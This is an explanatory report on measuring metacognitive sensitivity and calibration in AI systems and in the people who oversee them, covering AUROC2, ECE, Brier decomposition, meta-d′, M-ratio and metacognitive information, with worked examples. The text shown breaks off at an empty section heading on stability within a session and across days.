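# Measuring metacognitive sensitivity in AI systems and in the people who oversee them

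## What is the difference between calibrated confidence and knowing which answers are wrong?

Metacognition is the capacity to monitor and judge one's own thinking. Much of the research on it examines how confident people are in their answers and whether they are more confident when they are right. *The future of metacognition research* (Katyal and Fleming, 2024) recounts that psychologists have collected confidence ratings since the nineteenth century, but that metacognition became a prominent subject only in the 1970s and 1980s. In an early example, the psychologist John Flavell observed that older schoolchildren who studied for a while and then said they were ready for a recall test usually were, while younger children who said the same usually were not. Researchers now ask similar questions about AI systems, which can attach a confidence figure to an answer, either stated in words or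 computed from the model's internal probabilities. They also ask them about the people who oversee these systems and decide whether to accept, change or reject their output.

Confidence can go wrong in two ways. A doctor who is 95% sure of every diagnosis but correct on only 70% of them is badly calibrated. Lowering her confidence to 70% on every diagnosis would fix the calibration, but she would still lack metacognitive sensitivity, because she would be no surer of her correct diagnoses than of her mistaken ones.

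### Two tasks, and two properties of confidence

Experiments on confidence involve two tasks. The type 1 task is answering a question, and the type 2 task is judging whether that answer is right. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave language models sentences, about half of which had a "the" deleted. The models decided whether a word was missing (the type 1 task) and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5 (the type 2 task).

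The confidence ratings from such an experiment can be split into two groups, one for right answers and one for wrong. Metacognitive sensitivity is the distance between the groups on the confidence scale. Metacognitive bias is where the two groups sit overall on that scale, which reflects a general tendency to report confidence that is too high or too low. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use a similar picture to explain that bias "rides on top of" sensitivity, since both groups can move up or down the scale without moving apart.

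A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy at every level of confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of a calibrated system, which gets 80 of 100 predictions right when its confidence in each is 0.8. Calibration requires more than an absence of overall bias. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on half the days and a 30% chance on the other half. The average forecast is 60%, so if it rains on 60% of days, the forecaster has no overall bias. But if it rains equally often after both forecasts, the forecaster is poorly calibrated, because the 90% forecasts are far too high and the 30% forecasts far too low.

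Measuring calibration also requires confidence ratings that can be read as probabilities. An experimenter can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often such answers are right. A rating of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 cannot be checked this way, although a judge who gives 4s to right answers and 2s to wrong ones has some sensitivity.

The terminology is inconsistent. Weather forecasters call sensitivity "resolution", and statisticians and machine-learning researchers call it "discrimination". Fleming and Lau list "reliability" as another name for it, but in forecasting "reliability" refers to calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) applies the psychologists' term, "metacognitive sensitivity", to AI, and this report uses it with the same meaning for people and machines.

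A single self-assessment can't measure either property. If a man rates his memory at 9 out of 10 and does poorly on a memory test, he may have little insight into his lapses, or he may just tend to give high ratings. Katyal and Fleming say this is why researchers moved from questionnaires to experiments in which people answer many questions and rate their confidence in each answer.

### Signal detection theory

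The standard way to separate skill from bias comes from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under noise that dates from the 1950s. For the missing-word task, the theory assumes that each sentence gives the judge some amount of internal evidence that a word is missing. This evidence is noisy. Its values follow a bell curve for intact sentences and a second bell curve, equally wide but centred on a higher value, for sentences with a gap. Because the curves overlap, no cut-off gets every case right. The judge settles on a cut-off, called the criterion c, and answers "missing" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

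Two proportions describe the result. The hit rate is the share of gapped sentences that the judge calls "missing", and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that get the same answer. Skill at the task is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The result, d′ (d-prime), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion comes from the same two rates, as c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and equals zero when the cut-off lies midway between the peaks.

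A judge with an 84% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Suppose this judge becomes more reluctant to answer "missing" and raises the criterion by half a standard deviation. The hit rate drops to about 69% and the false-alarm rate to about 7%. With equal numbers of gapped and intact sentences, accuracy falls from 84% to 81% because c has changed, not because the judge has lost skill. The d′ is still 2, since z is now 0.5 for hits and −1.5 for false alarms.

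Fleming and Lau advise against applying the same formula to confidence, counting high confidence in a right answer as a hit and high confidence in a wrong answer as a false alarm. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width, which the type 2 task does not produce. Wrong answers come from the tail of a curve that extends past the criterion, so most of them lie just beyond it and their numbers drop steeply from there. When researchers simulated the measure, it shifted with metacognitive bias, which they had wanted to remove. Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy have a similar weakness. If a shy person gives nearly every answer a low rating, the ratings vary too little for a correlation to pick up much, even if that person is good at sensing their own mistakes.

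### From a moving threshold to AUROC2

The usual remedy is to drop the bell curves and try every dividing line between "high" and "low" confidence. With ratings from 1 to 4, the analyst first counts 2, 3 and 4 as high, then only 3 and 4, then only 4. Each division gives a type 2 hit rate, the share of right answers rated high, and a type 2 false-alarm rate, the share of wrong answers rated high. The analyst plots each pair as a point, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical, and joins the points from the bottom-left corner (nothing counts as high) to the top-right (everything does). The resulting line is the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

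AUROC2 is the area under this curve. If confidence has no connection with being right, hits and false alarms rise at the same rate, so the curve follows the diagonal and the area is 0.5. If every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, the curve goes straight up the left edge and the area is 1. AUROC2 is also the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half.

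AUROC2 depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. Adding ten points to every rating, or squeezing them all between 0.90 and 0.91 in the same order, does not change it. Unlike correlations, it is therefore unaffected by confidence bias, though it does depend on skill at the type 1 task. Machine-learning papers often report an ordinary, type 1 AUROC, which measures how well a score separates, for example, scans with a tumour from scans without one, whereas AUROC2 measures how well confidence separates correct readings of scans from incorrect ones.

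Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the other property, and here the numbers themselves count. In the version that Guo and colleagues use, the analyst divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and sorts the answers by confidence. Within each bin the analyst takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average of the gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

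ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

### Ten answers from three systems

Suppose three AI systems answer the same ten questions, and each gets eight right and two wrong. They differ only in the confidence they assign to each answer.

System A reports 80% confidence in each of its ten answers, and eight are correct. All ten fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. Every right answer ties with every wrong answer on confidence, so AUROC2 is 0.5.

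System B gives 95% confidence to each of its eight right answers and 90% to each of its two wrong ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 for the right answers and 0.90 for the wrong ones, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22, which is very poor, but AUROC2 is a perfect 1.0. Servajean and Servajean give a more extreme example, in which a judge gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one.

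System C looks more like a real system. It gives 95% confidence to six right answers and one wrong one, and 70% to two right answers and one wrong one. Its accuracy is 86% at the higher level, a gap of about 0.09, and 67% at the lower level, a gap of about 0.03, so ECE is about 0.075. With a threshold between the two levels, six of the eight right answers count as high confidence (a hit rate of 0.75), as does one of the two wrong answers (a false-alarm rate of 0.5). The area under the ROC curve through that point is 0.625. Counting pairs gives the same figure. Of the 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in six and ties in eight. Ties count as half, so AUROC2 is (6 + 4) ÷ 16.

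| System | Confidence on the 8 right answers | Confidence on the 2 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC2 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all | 80% on both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| B | 95% on all | 90% on both | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.164 |
| C | 95% on six, 70% on two | 95% on one, 70% on one | 0.075 | 0.625 | 0.159 |

The last column holds the Brier score, a popular single grade for probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. It barely distinguishes the three systems. Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, warns against relying on the total for this reason, and falls back on a decomposition that weather forecasters have used for decades:

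Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, and for all three systems it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. System A has no calibration gap and no resolution. System B has a resolution of 0.16, the highest possible for ten answers with eight right, but its reliability term of 0.164 cancels that advantage, so the two systems get almost the same score despite their opposite strengths.

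System A is easy to build. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always gives an ECE of zero. Manokhin's comparison of 21 classifiers on 30 prediction tasks includes one that only reports how common the outcome is. It had the best average rank for calibration and the worst for discrimination. (This was type 1 discrimination, between positive and negative cases, but the arithmetic is the same.) Some real models resemble System B. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested several open language models, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma-3, and found high ECE together with strong discrimination between right and wrong answers.

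ECE also has a weakness: it depends on how answers are grouped into bins, so a published ECE means little unless the binning is known. System B's figure of 0.22 depends on 90% and 95% landing in different bins. With ten bins they do, since Guo and colleagues count a value on a boundary as part of the lower bin. Merging the top two bins gives the same answers an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 80%, which lowers the ECE to 0.14.

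### Why rescaling repairs one property and leaves the other alone

Developers can often correct poor calibration after training, without changing the model. Platt scaling, a common method, replaces the model's confidence in each answer with σ(az + b), where z is the model's raw score for that answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The developer fits a and b using a set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

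For System B, let z be the log-odds of the stated confidence, which is 2.94 for 95% and 2.20 for 90%. With a = 12.3 and b = −31.6, the 95% becomes 99% and the 90% becomes 1%. ECE falls from 0.22 to 0.01, while AUROC2 stays at 1.0. System C needs a smaller correction, from 95% to 86% and from 70% to 67%, which brings its ECE to zero and leaves its AUROC2 at 0.625. Recalibration cannot help System A, because all ten answers have a stated confidence of 80% and any function of that value gives them all the same number.

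*proxymate* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faulty proxy measures, gives a short proof that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and a strictly increasing function keeps every pair of scores in the same order. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever *a* is positive.

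Manokhin states the theorem slightly too broadly, for any function that never reverses an order. The function must be strictly increasing, because a flat stretch turns different scores into ties. Histogram binning, another calibration method, replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of right answers in that bin. Applied to System B with one bin from 80% to 100%, it gives all ten answers a confidence of 80%. ECE falls to zero, but AUROC2 drops from 1.0 to 0.5, and System B becomes identical to System A. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against histogram binning for systems that must choose which cases to answer, because it destroys the order within each bin.

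Temperature scaling, a one-parameter relative of Platt scaling, is another partial exception. It divides all of a model's raw scores by the same number. With two possible answers, this preserves the order of cases by confidence. With three or more, the top probability also depends on how the remaining scores are spread, so the order can change. The effect seems to be small. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. When Rabanser and Papernot applied it to three image classifiers on the same dataset, ECE improved each time, but the classifiers were hardly any better at setting aside the cases they would get wrong. Averaging five separately trained networks helped more, because it can change how cases rank by confidence.

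*Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) examined models that predict how long cancer patients will survive. Platt scaling improved the calibration of all three models in its main experiment but did not change their ranking scores, which measure how well a model orders patients by risk. To improve the ranking, a developer has to add information the old score did not contain, through more training, more data about each case or a second model.

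### What an overseer needs from the number

An overseer usually uses a confidence figure to decide whether to accept an answer or check it. Suppose a check always exposes an error, and missing an error is eight times as bad as the effort of checking. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above one in eight, or 12.5%.

System A's stated chance of error is 20% for every answer, so the overseer checks all ten, for a loss of ten units. That figure is calibrated, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. System B has perfect sensitivity, but its stated chances of error are 5% and 10%, both below the threshold for checking. The overseer checks nothing and misses both errors, for a loss of sixteen units, the highest of the three. After Platt scaling, System B's loss falls to two units because the overseer checks exactly the two wrong answers. With System C, the overseer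 checks the three answers given at 70% confidence and catches one error, but misses another given at 95%, for a loss of eleven units. Correcting System C's calibration reduces the loss by only one unit, because the stated chances of error for both groups then exceed the threshold and the overseer checks everything.

According to Servajean and Servajean, poor calibration leads the user to misread the score, and a lack of sensitivity makes the score uninformative. An overseer with experience of System B's past errors could treat its 90% as a warning and do well without rescaling, but untrained users tend to take the figure at face value. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people's trust rose with an AI's stated confidence even when the AI gave inaccurate information.

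A model that scores well on both measures can still be wrong when it is highly confident. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, found AUROC2 values between 0.80 and 0.96. One of the models still got 6 answers wrong among the 819 Portuguese answers it gave with at least 97% confidence. That error rate of 0.7% is well below the 3% that 97% confidence allows, but an overseer can't tell from these figures which six answers are wrong.

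## How is metacognitive sensitivity separated from skill at the task?

AUROC2 depends on skill at the type 1 task, so the same person will usually have a higher AUROC2 on an easy test than on a hard one, even if she monitors herself equally well on both. A strong AI model has the same advantage over a weak one. Psychologists therefore distinguish metacognitive sensitivity from metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what a given level of skill at the task allows. To measure efficiency, they need to know how sensitive a perfect self-monitor with the same skill would be.

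### Why better judges look more sensitive

In signal detection theory, the same evidence produces both an answer and the confidence in it. In the missing-word task, evidence far above the criterion produces a confident "missing", evidence far below it a confident "intact", and evidence close to it a hesitant answer. If the two bell curves lie far apart, the evidence behind an error rarely gets far past the criterion, so most errors come with low confidence. If the curves overlap heavily, that evidence gets far past the criterion more often, so confidence distinguishes errors less well from right answers. At a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and answers are right only by chance. As Fleming and Lau point out, even a perfect self-monitor could not tell these right answers from wrong ones.

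Suppose two ideal observers, who use all of their evidence both to answer and to rate their confidence, differ only in skill. Both place their criterion midway between the curves and report high confidence whenever the evidence is more than one unit (one standard deviation) from it.

The first observer has a d′ of 1. For a gapped sentence, the evidence exceeds the criterion 69% of the time and exceeds it by more than one unit 31% of the time, so 45% of the correct "gapped" answers get high confidence (0.31 ÷ 0.69). For an intact sentence, those figures are 31% and 7%, so 22% of the wrong "gapped" answers get high confidence. By symmetry, the "intact" answers have the same rates.

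The second observer has a d′ of 2 and gives high confidence to 59% of right answers (0.50 ÷ 0.84) and 14% of wrong ones (0.023 ÷ 0.159). If both observers rated their confidence on a fine scale, their AUROC2 values would be about 0.66 for the first and 0.80 for the second. Both use all their evidence when rating confidence, so the gap comes entirely from skill at the task.

AUROC2 also depends on where the observer places the criterion. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 1 answers "intact" almost every time. Its errors are then almost always gapped sentences, so spotting them becomes the same task as telling gapped sentences from intact ones. AUROC2 rises from 0.66 towards 0.76 although d′ has not changed. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, found that the area under the type 2 curve is largest at extreme criteria.

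Experimenters can sometimes avoid the problem by adjusting the task's difficulty for each participant until everyone gets the same share of answers right, then comparing AUROC2 directly. Otherwise they have to model how skill affects sensitivity.

### Building meta-d′

Signal detection theory predicts an ideal observer's type 2 curve from d′ and the criterion. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed reversing this calculation in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. They defined meta-d′ as the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that a judge actually gave.

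Suppose a woman answers with a d′ of 2 and no bias, but gives high confidence to 45% of her right answers and 22% of her wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would have the same rates, so her meta-d′ is 1. Her M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is 0.5.

Real data usually have more than two levels of confidence and some bias towards one answer, so researchers find meta-d′ by fitting a model. They start from a table of counts. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, gives an example with three levels of confidence, relabelled here for the missing-word task:

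| Sentence | "Intact", confidence 3 | "Intact", confidence 2 | "Intact", confidence 1 | "Missing", confidence 1 | "Missing", confidence 2 | "Missing", confidence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Gapped | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

The answers alone determine d′ and the criterion, c. The judge answered "missing" for 128 of 146 gapped sentences (88%) and 16 of 186 intact ones (9%), so d′ is 2.52 and c is 0.10.

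Next come the curves of an ideal observer. For "missing" answers, with high confidence starting at a threshold k, the rates are

type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(k − d′/2)] ÷ [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

type 2 false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ(k + d′/2)] ÷ [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)],

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Each numerator is the chance that the evidence exceeds the confidence threshold, and each denominator is the chance that it exceeds the criterion. Moving k upwards from c traces out a type 2 curve, and mirror-image formulas cover the "intact" answers. Every value of d′ has its own curve, and for a given bias these curves do not overlap, so a single observed point is enough to identify one of them.

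Each candidate value of meta-d′ also needs a criterion. The usual method fixes the relative criterion, c′ = c ÷ d′, at the value calculated from the judge's answers. Maniscalco and Lau (2014) explain why in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, using an observer whose d′ is 3 and whose c is 1. This criterion lies between the midpoint of the two curves and the peak of the upper one. If d′ fell to 1 while c stayed at 1, the criterion would lie beyond that peak, and the observer would miss most gapped sentences. Reducing c to 0.33 keeps c′ at one third and leaves the criterion in a similar place relative to both curves.

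The last step is a maximum-likelihood fit. For any meta-d′ and any set of confidence thresholds, the model gives the probability of each confidence level for each combination of sentence and answer. The likelihood of the data is proportional to

L = ∏ P(confidence level | sentence, answer)^count,

a product over all twelve cells of the table. A computer searches for the meta-d′ and the four thresholds (two for each answer) that make L as large as possible. Because every probability is conditional on the sentence and the answer, the fit ignores how often the judge was right. It uses only how confidence was spread within the right answers and within the wrong ones.

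In Fleming's example, the judge gave top confidence to 70% of the right "missing" answers. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2.52 who did the same would also give top confidence to 14% of the wrong ones, but this judge did so for only one in 16 (6%). The judge did worse than the ideal on "intact" answers, giving top confidence to three of the 18 wrong ones (17%), compared with an ideal rate of 6%. A single meta-d′ has to fit both kinds of answer, and the best value is about 2.3, which gives an M-ratio of about 0.9. Because the judge made so few confident errors, the standard error of meta-d′ is roughly 0.3, so the judge's confidence may well track accuracy as closely as the ideal observer's.

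### Reading the M-ratio

When the M-ratio is 1, the judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as an ideal observer's would at the same level of skill. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the answer and the confidence rating. In the visual task that Maniscalco and Lau used to introduce the measure, participants' metacognitive sensitivity was close to ideal but significantly below it.

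Noise that affects only the confidence rating can produce an M-ratio below 1. In their 2014 chapter, Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials by an observer with a d′ of 2 who rated confidence from a copy of the evidence with added noise of one standard deviation. The fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.07, whereas it would have been 2 without the added noise. But the cause of a low M-ratio can't be identified from the ratio alone, and Maniscalco and Lau call meta-d′ "descriptive but not explanatory". For example, confidence thresholds that drift from trial to trial also lower the M-ratio.

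The M-ratio can also exceed 1, because people sometimes have more evidence when rating confidence than when answering, while the model's ideal observer does not. For example, someone answering under time pressure may press the wrong key and notice a moment later. Barrett and colleagues simulated an observer whose evidence kept accumulating after the answer, and meta-d′ exceeded d′ wherever they placed the criterion and the confidence thresholds. When the evidence decayed instead, meta-d′ was below d′. Fleming adds that people may draw on hunches, or on knowledge of other things that affect their performance.

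A very high M-ratio can simply result from a small d′. If d′ is 0.2, a meta-d′ of 0.4 gives an M-ratio of 2, even though the two values differ by only 0.2, which sampling error could easily produce. Some researchers therefore report the difference, meta-d′ − d′. Others take the logarithm of the ratio, which makes extreme values less influential and treats 0.5 and 2 as equally far from 1.

Efficiency is also not always the quantity of interest. Two judges with a meta-d′ of 1 are equally sensitive, even if their d′ values are 1 and 2, but their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5 respectively. That difference matters to a psychologist studying self-monitoring. An overseer deciding which answers to check needs confidence ratings that expose errors, and adjusting for the judge's skill does not help with that.

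### Small samples and the hierarchical version

Meta-d′ depends heavily on confident errors, which skilled judges rarely make. When a rate is close to 0 or 1, one such error more or less can change the estimate a lot. Barrett and colleagues simulated participants who completed 50 trials each and found that estimates of meta-d′ varied more than estimates of d′. When cells of the table are empty, analysts often add a fraction of a trial to every cell, which introduces a bias.

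Fleming's HMeta-d deals with these problems by estimating the M-ratios of everyone in a group together with the group's distribution. It is a hierarchical Bayesian model, so it treats each person's M-ratio as a draw from that distribution. The model works with the logarithm of the M-ratio. It starts with a broad prior distribution for the group average, which Fleming chose to cover 167 estimates from earlier experiments, and updates it with the counts. People with little data have less influence on the group average, and their own estimates move closer to it. The more common procedure, fitting each person separately and then comparing the averages, gives imprecise estimates the same weight as precise ones.

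Fleming compared the methods on simulated groups of 20 people whose true M-ratio he had set. When each person was fitted separately with fewer than about 200 trials, tests of the group average produced too many false positives, meaning they wrongly showed a difference from the true value. Separate fits also tended to underestimate the M-ratio when d′ was low and overestimate it when d′ was high. HMeta-d kept false positives under control down to about 50 trials per person. A Bayesian method can look accurate because the true value is close to its prior, so Fleming also simulated groups with M-ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, and HMeta-d recovered those values too. With about 20 trials per person and a high d′, every method overestimated the ratio.

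The hierarchical version is therefore most useful for comparing groups when data are scarce, as they often are with patients. Fleming applied it to seven people with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex and 19 healthy people, who judged which of two patches contained more dots. The patients' M-ratio was lower, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. A maximum-likelihood fit is simpler when there are plenty of trials and researchers are interested in particular individuals. Individual estimates from HMeta-d are unsuitable for a t-test because the model uses everyone's data to produce each one, so they are not independent.

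### What the model assumes

*Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) calls the M-ratio the "quasi-gold standard" for metacognitive efficiency. But the M-ratio depends on several assumptions, which HMeta-d shares.

The task must have two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers, because the fit needs a table like the one above. For tasks with more answers, Fleming suggests using AUROC2 instead, though it does not correct for skill. Many tests of language models are difficult to fit because they use open-ended questions, which have no fixed set of answers.

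The evidence must follow two bell curves of equal width. Barrett and colleagues consider this a safer assumption when people tell two things apart than when they detect whether something is there, as they do in the missing-word task. If gapped sentences produced more variable evidence than intact ones, even a perfect self-monitor's confidence would be more informative after a "missing" answer than after an "intact" one. Fleming's example counts show that pattern, which could come from curves of unequal width or from a judge who monitors one kind of answer better than the other. Maniscalco and Lau simulated both situations and found that a model of either could fit data generated by the other. Maniscalco's guide to the software, *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, recommends assuming equal widths unless the experimenter can estimate them without using confidence ratings,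 for example by changing the rewards for each answer.

The model also leaves out changes of mind. According to *The statConfR package for R*, which documents software for modelling confidence, the original method implies that the evidence behind the confidence rating never contradicts the answer. A judge in this model can therefore be unsure of an answer but cannot conclude that it was probably wrong.

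Finally, the criterion and thresholds must stay fixed, and the questions should be about equally difficult. Suppose instead that a contestant in a true-or-false quiz knows 38% of the answers, guesses the other 62%, and can always tell which she is doing. She gets 69% right, the same as an unbiased observer with a d′ of 1. If she reports high confidence only when she knows the answer, she does so for 55% of her right answers and none of her wrong ones. No finite meta-d′ fits these data, because bell curves always produce some confident errors. Her M-ratio would be enormous, although she has only noticed when she was guessing. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) uses a similar know-or-guess case as a reason for caution about any measure that depends on d′.

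### Metacognitive information

Dayan's alternative does not ask what kind of evidence produced the confidence ratings. It measures how much a rating reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If a judge is right with probability p, the entropy of correctness is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when right and wrong answers are equally likely, 0.72 bits when 80% are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Metacognitive information, or meta-I, is the mutual information between correctness and confidence:

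meta-I = H(correctness) − H(correctness | confidence).

The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the confidence rating is known. To find it, the analyst calculates the entropy for the answers at each confidence level, then averages the results, weighting each level by how often the judge used it.

Dayan works through an example from an experiment in which people judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right. One participant answered 855 of 998 trials correctly, which gives an entropy of 0.593 bits. Splitting the confidence ratings into high and low produces these figures:

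| Confidence | Answers | Right | Entropy of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 420 | 415 | 0.093 bits |
| Low | 578 | 440 | 0.793 bits |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.499 bits, so meta-I is 0.593 − 0.499 = 0.094 bits. Dividing by the original 0.593 bits gives the normalised form, about 0.16. Knowing whether this participant was confident removes 16% of the uncertainty about whether the answer was right.

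The same calculation works for the three AI systems introduced earlier, each of which got eight of ten answers right. System A gave every answer the same confidence, so its meta-I is zero. System B's two confidence levels separated right from wrong perfectly, which removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty and gives a normalised value of 1. System C's confidence levels, with an AUROC2 of 0.625, remove 0.03 bits, or about 4%.

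Dayan's basic formula needs only a confidence level and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. It does not assume bell-shaped distributions or depend on the number of possible answers, so it applies unchanged to a four-option question or an open-ended one, provided that someone can mark the answers. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, disputes that the number of possible answers is irrelevant and proposes a variant for tasks with more than two alternatives, which takes account of the particular stimulus and response on each trial.

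Meta-I has drawbacks too. It ignores the order of the confidence levels. If System B gave its higher confidence to the wrong answers and its lower confidence to the right ones, AUROC2 would fall from 1 to 0 but meta-I would stay at its maximum. Meta-I also tends to increase when judges can use more levels. In the tilt experiment it rose, on average, as Dayan divided the ratings into finer levels, up to ten. Dayan considers this an advantage over meta-d′, which does not increase in this way, but it means that meta-I values from a 3-point scale and a 100-point scale are not directly comparable. A judge who uses the top level for nearly everything will usually have a low meta-I, so metacognitive bias can still affect the measure. In small samples, chance differences in accuracy between levels inflate the estimate. Dayan corrects for this by shuffling the data to see how much apparent information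 arises by chance.

Dividing meta-I by the entropy of correctness does not remove the effect of skill. With only two confidence levels, high and low, the ideal observer described earlier with a d′ of 1 has a meta-I of 0.036 bits out of 0.89, and the one with a d′ of 2 has 0.085 bits out of 0.63. The normalised values are 4% and 13%, although both observers monitor themselves perfectly. Dayan also proposes dividing meta-I by the amount an ideal observer with the same d′ would achieve. Both observers score 1 if that benchmark uses the same two levels. But this version needs a value of d′ and assumes bell curves again, so it shares the limits of the M-ratio.

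The better choice depends on where the confidence comes from. When the same evidence drives both answers and confidence, comparison with an ideal observer of equal skill is informative. Dayan found that this version of meta-I closely tracked the M-ratio in the tilt experiment. The comparison is less useful when confidence draws on a much better source than the answers do. Dayan simulated this with a d′ of 1 for the answers and excellent independent information for the confidence ratings. The M-ratio was 4.5, and meta-I was 12 times the ideal observer's. The share of uncertainty removed was 70%, which is easier to interpret because it cannot exceed 100%.

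Meyen, Göppert and Franz warn in *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?* that model-based measures, including meta-d′ and the M-ratio, can fail to separate skill from self-monitoring. Rahnev (2025) examined how often they fail in practice by testing the existing measures against one another.

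## How reliable are these measures in people?

In theory, the M-ratio removes the effect of skill at the task. Until recently, few studies had checked whether it does so in people, or whether someone who scores well one week will score well the next. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. The data came from more than 1,000 people, who all did perceptual tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a grid contained more X's or O's.

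Five of the measures are raw scores: meta-d′, AUROC2, two kinds of correlation between confidence and accuracy, and the gap between average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Each also has a ratio version, which divides the score by the value that signal detection theory predicts for an ideal observer of the same skill, and a difference version, which subtracts that value from the score. The M-ratio is one of the five ratios. The other two measures come from process models, which describe step by step how a person arrives at a confidence rating. Meta-noise is the random error in the thresholds between confidence levels, and meta-uncertainty is how unsure people are about how noisy their own evidence is.

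### Validity, precision and unwanted influences

Rahnev tested validity by altering the confidence ratings in a small share of trials, lowering them by one point after a right answer and raising them by one point after a wrong one. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should. In the largest dataset, altering 2% of trials lowered the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% lowered it to 0.72. This fairly undemanding test confirms that the scores depend on the link between confidence and accuracy, but not that they capture a lasting trait.

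The same procedure can measure precision by comparing the drop with a score's usual variation between batches of trials. With batches of 400 trials, damaging 2% of them lowered the scores by about one standard deviation on average. With batches of 50, the drop was only a third of a standard deviation, which is easy to miss. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty was little more than half as precise.

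Rahnev then compared easier and harder versions of the same task. All five raw scores rose steeply when the task was easier, by 2.5 standard deviations for meta-d′ and 2.3 for AUROC2. The M-ratio fell by 0.18 standard deviations, so it slightly overcorrects for skill. Meta-d′ − d′ fell by 0.58, so it overcorrects much more.

Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains why subtracting d′ from meta-d′ works badly. Someone who picks confidence ratings at random has a meta-d′ of zero whatever their skill. The ratio meta-d′/d′ therefore stays at zero, but the difference is −d′, which falls as skill improves even though the person's self-monitoring has not changed.

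Guggenmos also estimated how much the M-ratio still depends on skill, using 1,757 people from the Confidence Database who had completed at least 400 trials and performed clearly above chance. Because d′ is part of the M-ratio, an error in measuring d′ could create a false relationship between the two, so he calculated d′ from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other half. The M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each additional unit of d′. That is small compared with a typical M-ratio of 0.8, but researchers running a large study could mistake it for a difference in self-monitoring between skilled and unskilled groups. When Guggenmos used the hierarchical version to score individuals, which is not its main purpose, the M-ratio fell by 0.19 per unit. Some of this relationship may be real, since people who put more effort into answering may have less left for monitoring themselves.

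Metacognitive bias has a moderate effect on these measures. Rahnev recoded people's ratings to imitate a preference for the upper or lower part of the scale. The shift towards high confidence raised the M-ratio by 0.27 standard deviations and AUROC2 by 0.51. AUROC2 depends only on the order of the ratings. But on a four-level scale, a person who favours high ratings has to give the same top rating to different degrees of confidence, which loses their order.

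Response bias, the tendency to choose one answer more often than the other, had no detectable effect on any measure. But only ten people were tested, and they rated their confidence only as high or low, so this result can't rule out the effect of extreme criteria that Barrett and colleagues found in simulations.

### Stability within a session and across days

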